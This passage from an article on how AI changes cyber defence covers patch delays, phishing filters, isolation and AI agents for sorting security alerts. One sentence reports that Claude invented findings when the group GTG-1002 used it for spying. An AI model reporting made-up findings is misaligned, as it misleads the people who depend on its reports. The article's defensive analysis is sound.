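Advice to look out for bad spelling, however, has lost much of its value, and Verizon jokes in a footnote to its report that staff should now look for em dashes. A second security check doesn't stop device code phishing, because the victim completes the check for the attacker. Huntress recommends cancelling stolen login tokens and setting stricter rules on which sign-ins an organisation allows. Neither measure is new, but an organisation with only the usual passwords, filters and phone prompts would have to add both.

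Fixing flaws quickly is harder. In 2025 the median organisation took 43 days to fix a listed flaw completely, up from 32 the year before. Verizon also examined 527 million instances of such flaws on individual systems and found 35% still open after 28 days. Between 60% and 70% were still open after a week, a share that had hardly changed in years, even at well-run organisations. Verizon's researchers wonder whether the one-week figure is close to a practical limit.

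An organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix is safe if attackers need two months to turn that fix into an exploit. If they need only a week, most of its vulnerable systems are still open when the attack begins, so the same defence protects much less. The first BlueMoon attacks came three weeks after the fix became public, before Chrome's users had it, and the PaperCut attackers went from research to mass attack in about a day.

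Organisations can't fix every flaw in time, so they have to choose which to fix first. Verizon found that the chance of attackers returning to a flaw drops by about half once they have left it alone for 30 days, by half again at 90 days and again at around nine months. Security staff could therefore start with the flaws that attackers have used most recently. But the researchers think this pattern exists because attackers can build and maintain only so many exploits at a time. They warn that AI could remove that limit, making old flaws more likely to come back into use. That would change defenders' priorities, even if the overall list of things they should do stayed the same.

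Email filters need faster updates too. Dan Rapp, Proofpoint's chief AI and data officer, told TechRepublic in 2025 that the company has to train its detection tools continuously. LLMs can be too expensive and slow to train for this, so Proofpoint built smaller models that it updates two or three times a week. In the invented example at the start of this section, if the share of careless emails the filter stopped fell from 80% to 60%, those emails would claim 24 victims, more than the careful emails did.

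Ian Pratt, HP's head of security for personal computers, argues that detection can't keep up when attackers can repackage malware in minutes, so organisations should rely on it less and open unknown links and attachments in an isolated environment. Isolation works equally well however polished the malware is and however quickly the attacker produced it. It therefore fits Larson's view that AI doesn't change what defenders should do, though it replaces part of the defence she expects to stay the same.

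However, isolation doesn't stop every attack. Browsers already isolate web pages, but BlueMoon escaped that isolation. A container for files can't stop a victim from approving an attacker's sign-in on Microsoft's real website, or from paying a false invoice after an ordinary exchange of emails. Cofense found that 18% of malicious emails in 2025 relied on conversation alone, with no link or attachment to isolate.

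Cisco Talos recommends that defenders use AI agents themselves. Its researchers expect a flood of new flaws, alerts and break-ins, and want agents to sort the alerts so that human analysts can focus on the important ones. They predict that organisations without such help will soon struggle to catch up. Like Larson, Talos found that an attacker's skill largely determines what AI adds, but it drew a different conclusion for defenders because skilled attackers are gaining so much.

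The case for agents is strong where there are more alerts than people can read. But Talos presents it as a forecast and gives no measurements of how well agents sort alerts. Defenders can also rely on AI too much. Claude invented findings when GTG-1002 used it for spying, and a defender's agent could do more damage by wrongly dismissing an alert than by wasting an analyst's time. A security team would need to check a sample of the dismissed alerts, which takes expertise that small organisations tend to lack.

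Larson's advice is hardest for small organisations to follow. Dhawan, who was promoting a company Proofpoint had bought to serve them, said that antivirus software, a firewall and a spam filter used to be enough for these organisations but no longer are. But Sophos also found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees were falling further behind larger ones at stopping ransomware before it encrypts their data, and Verizon's researchers worry that cheap automated attacks will widen the gap between organisations that can afford good security and those that can't. A small company may know which server it needs to update but have nobody free to do it until the following week.
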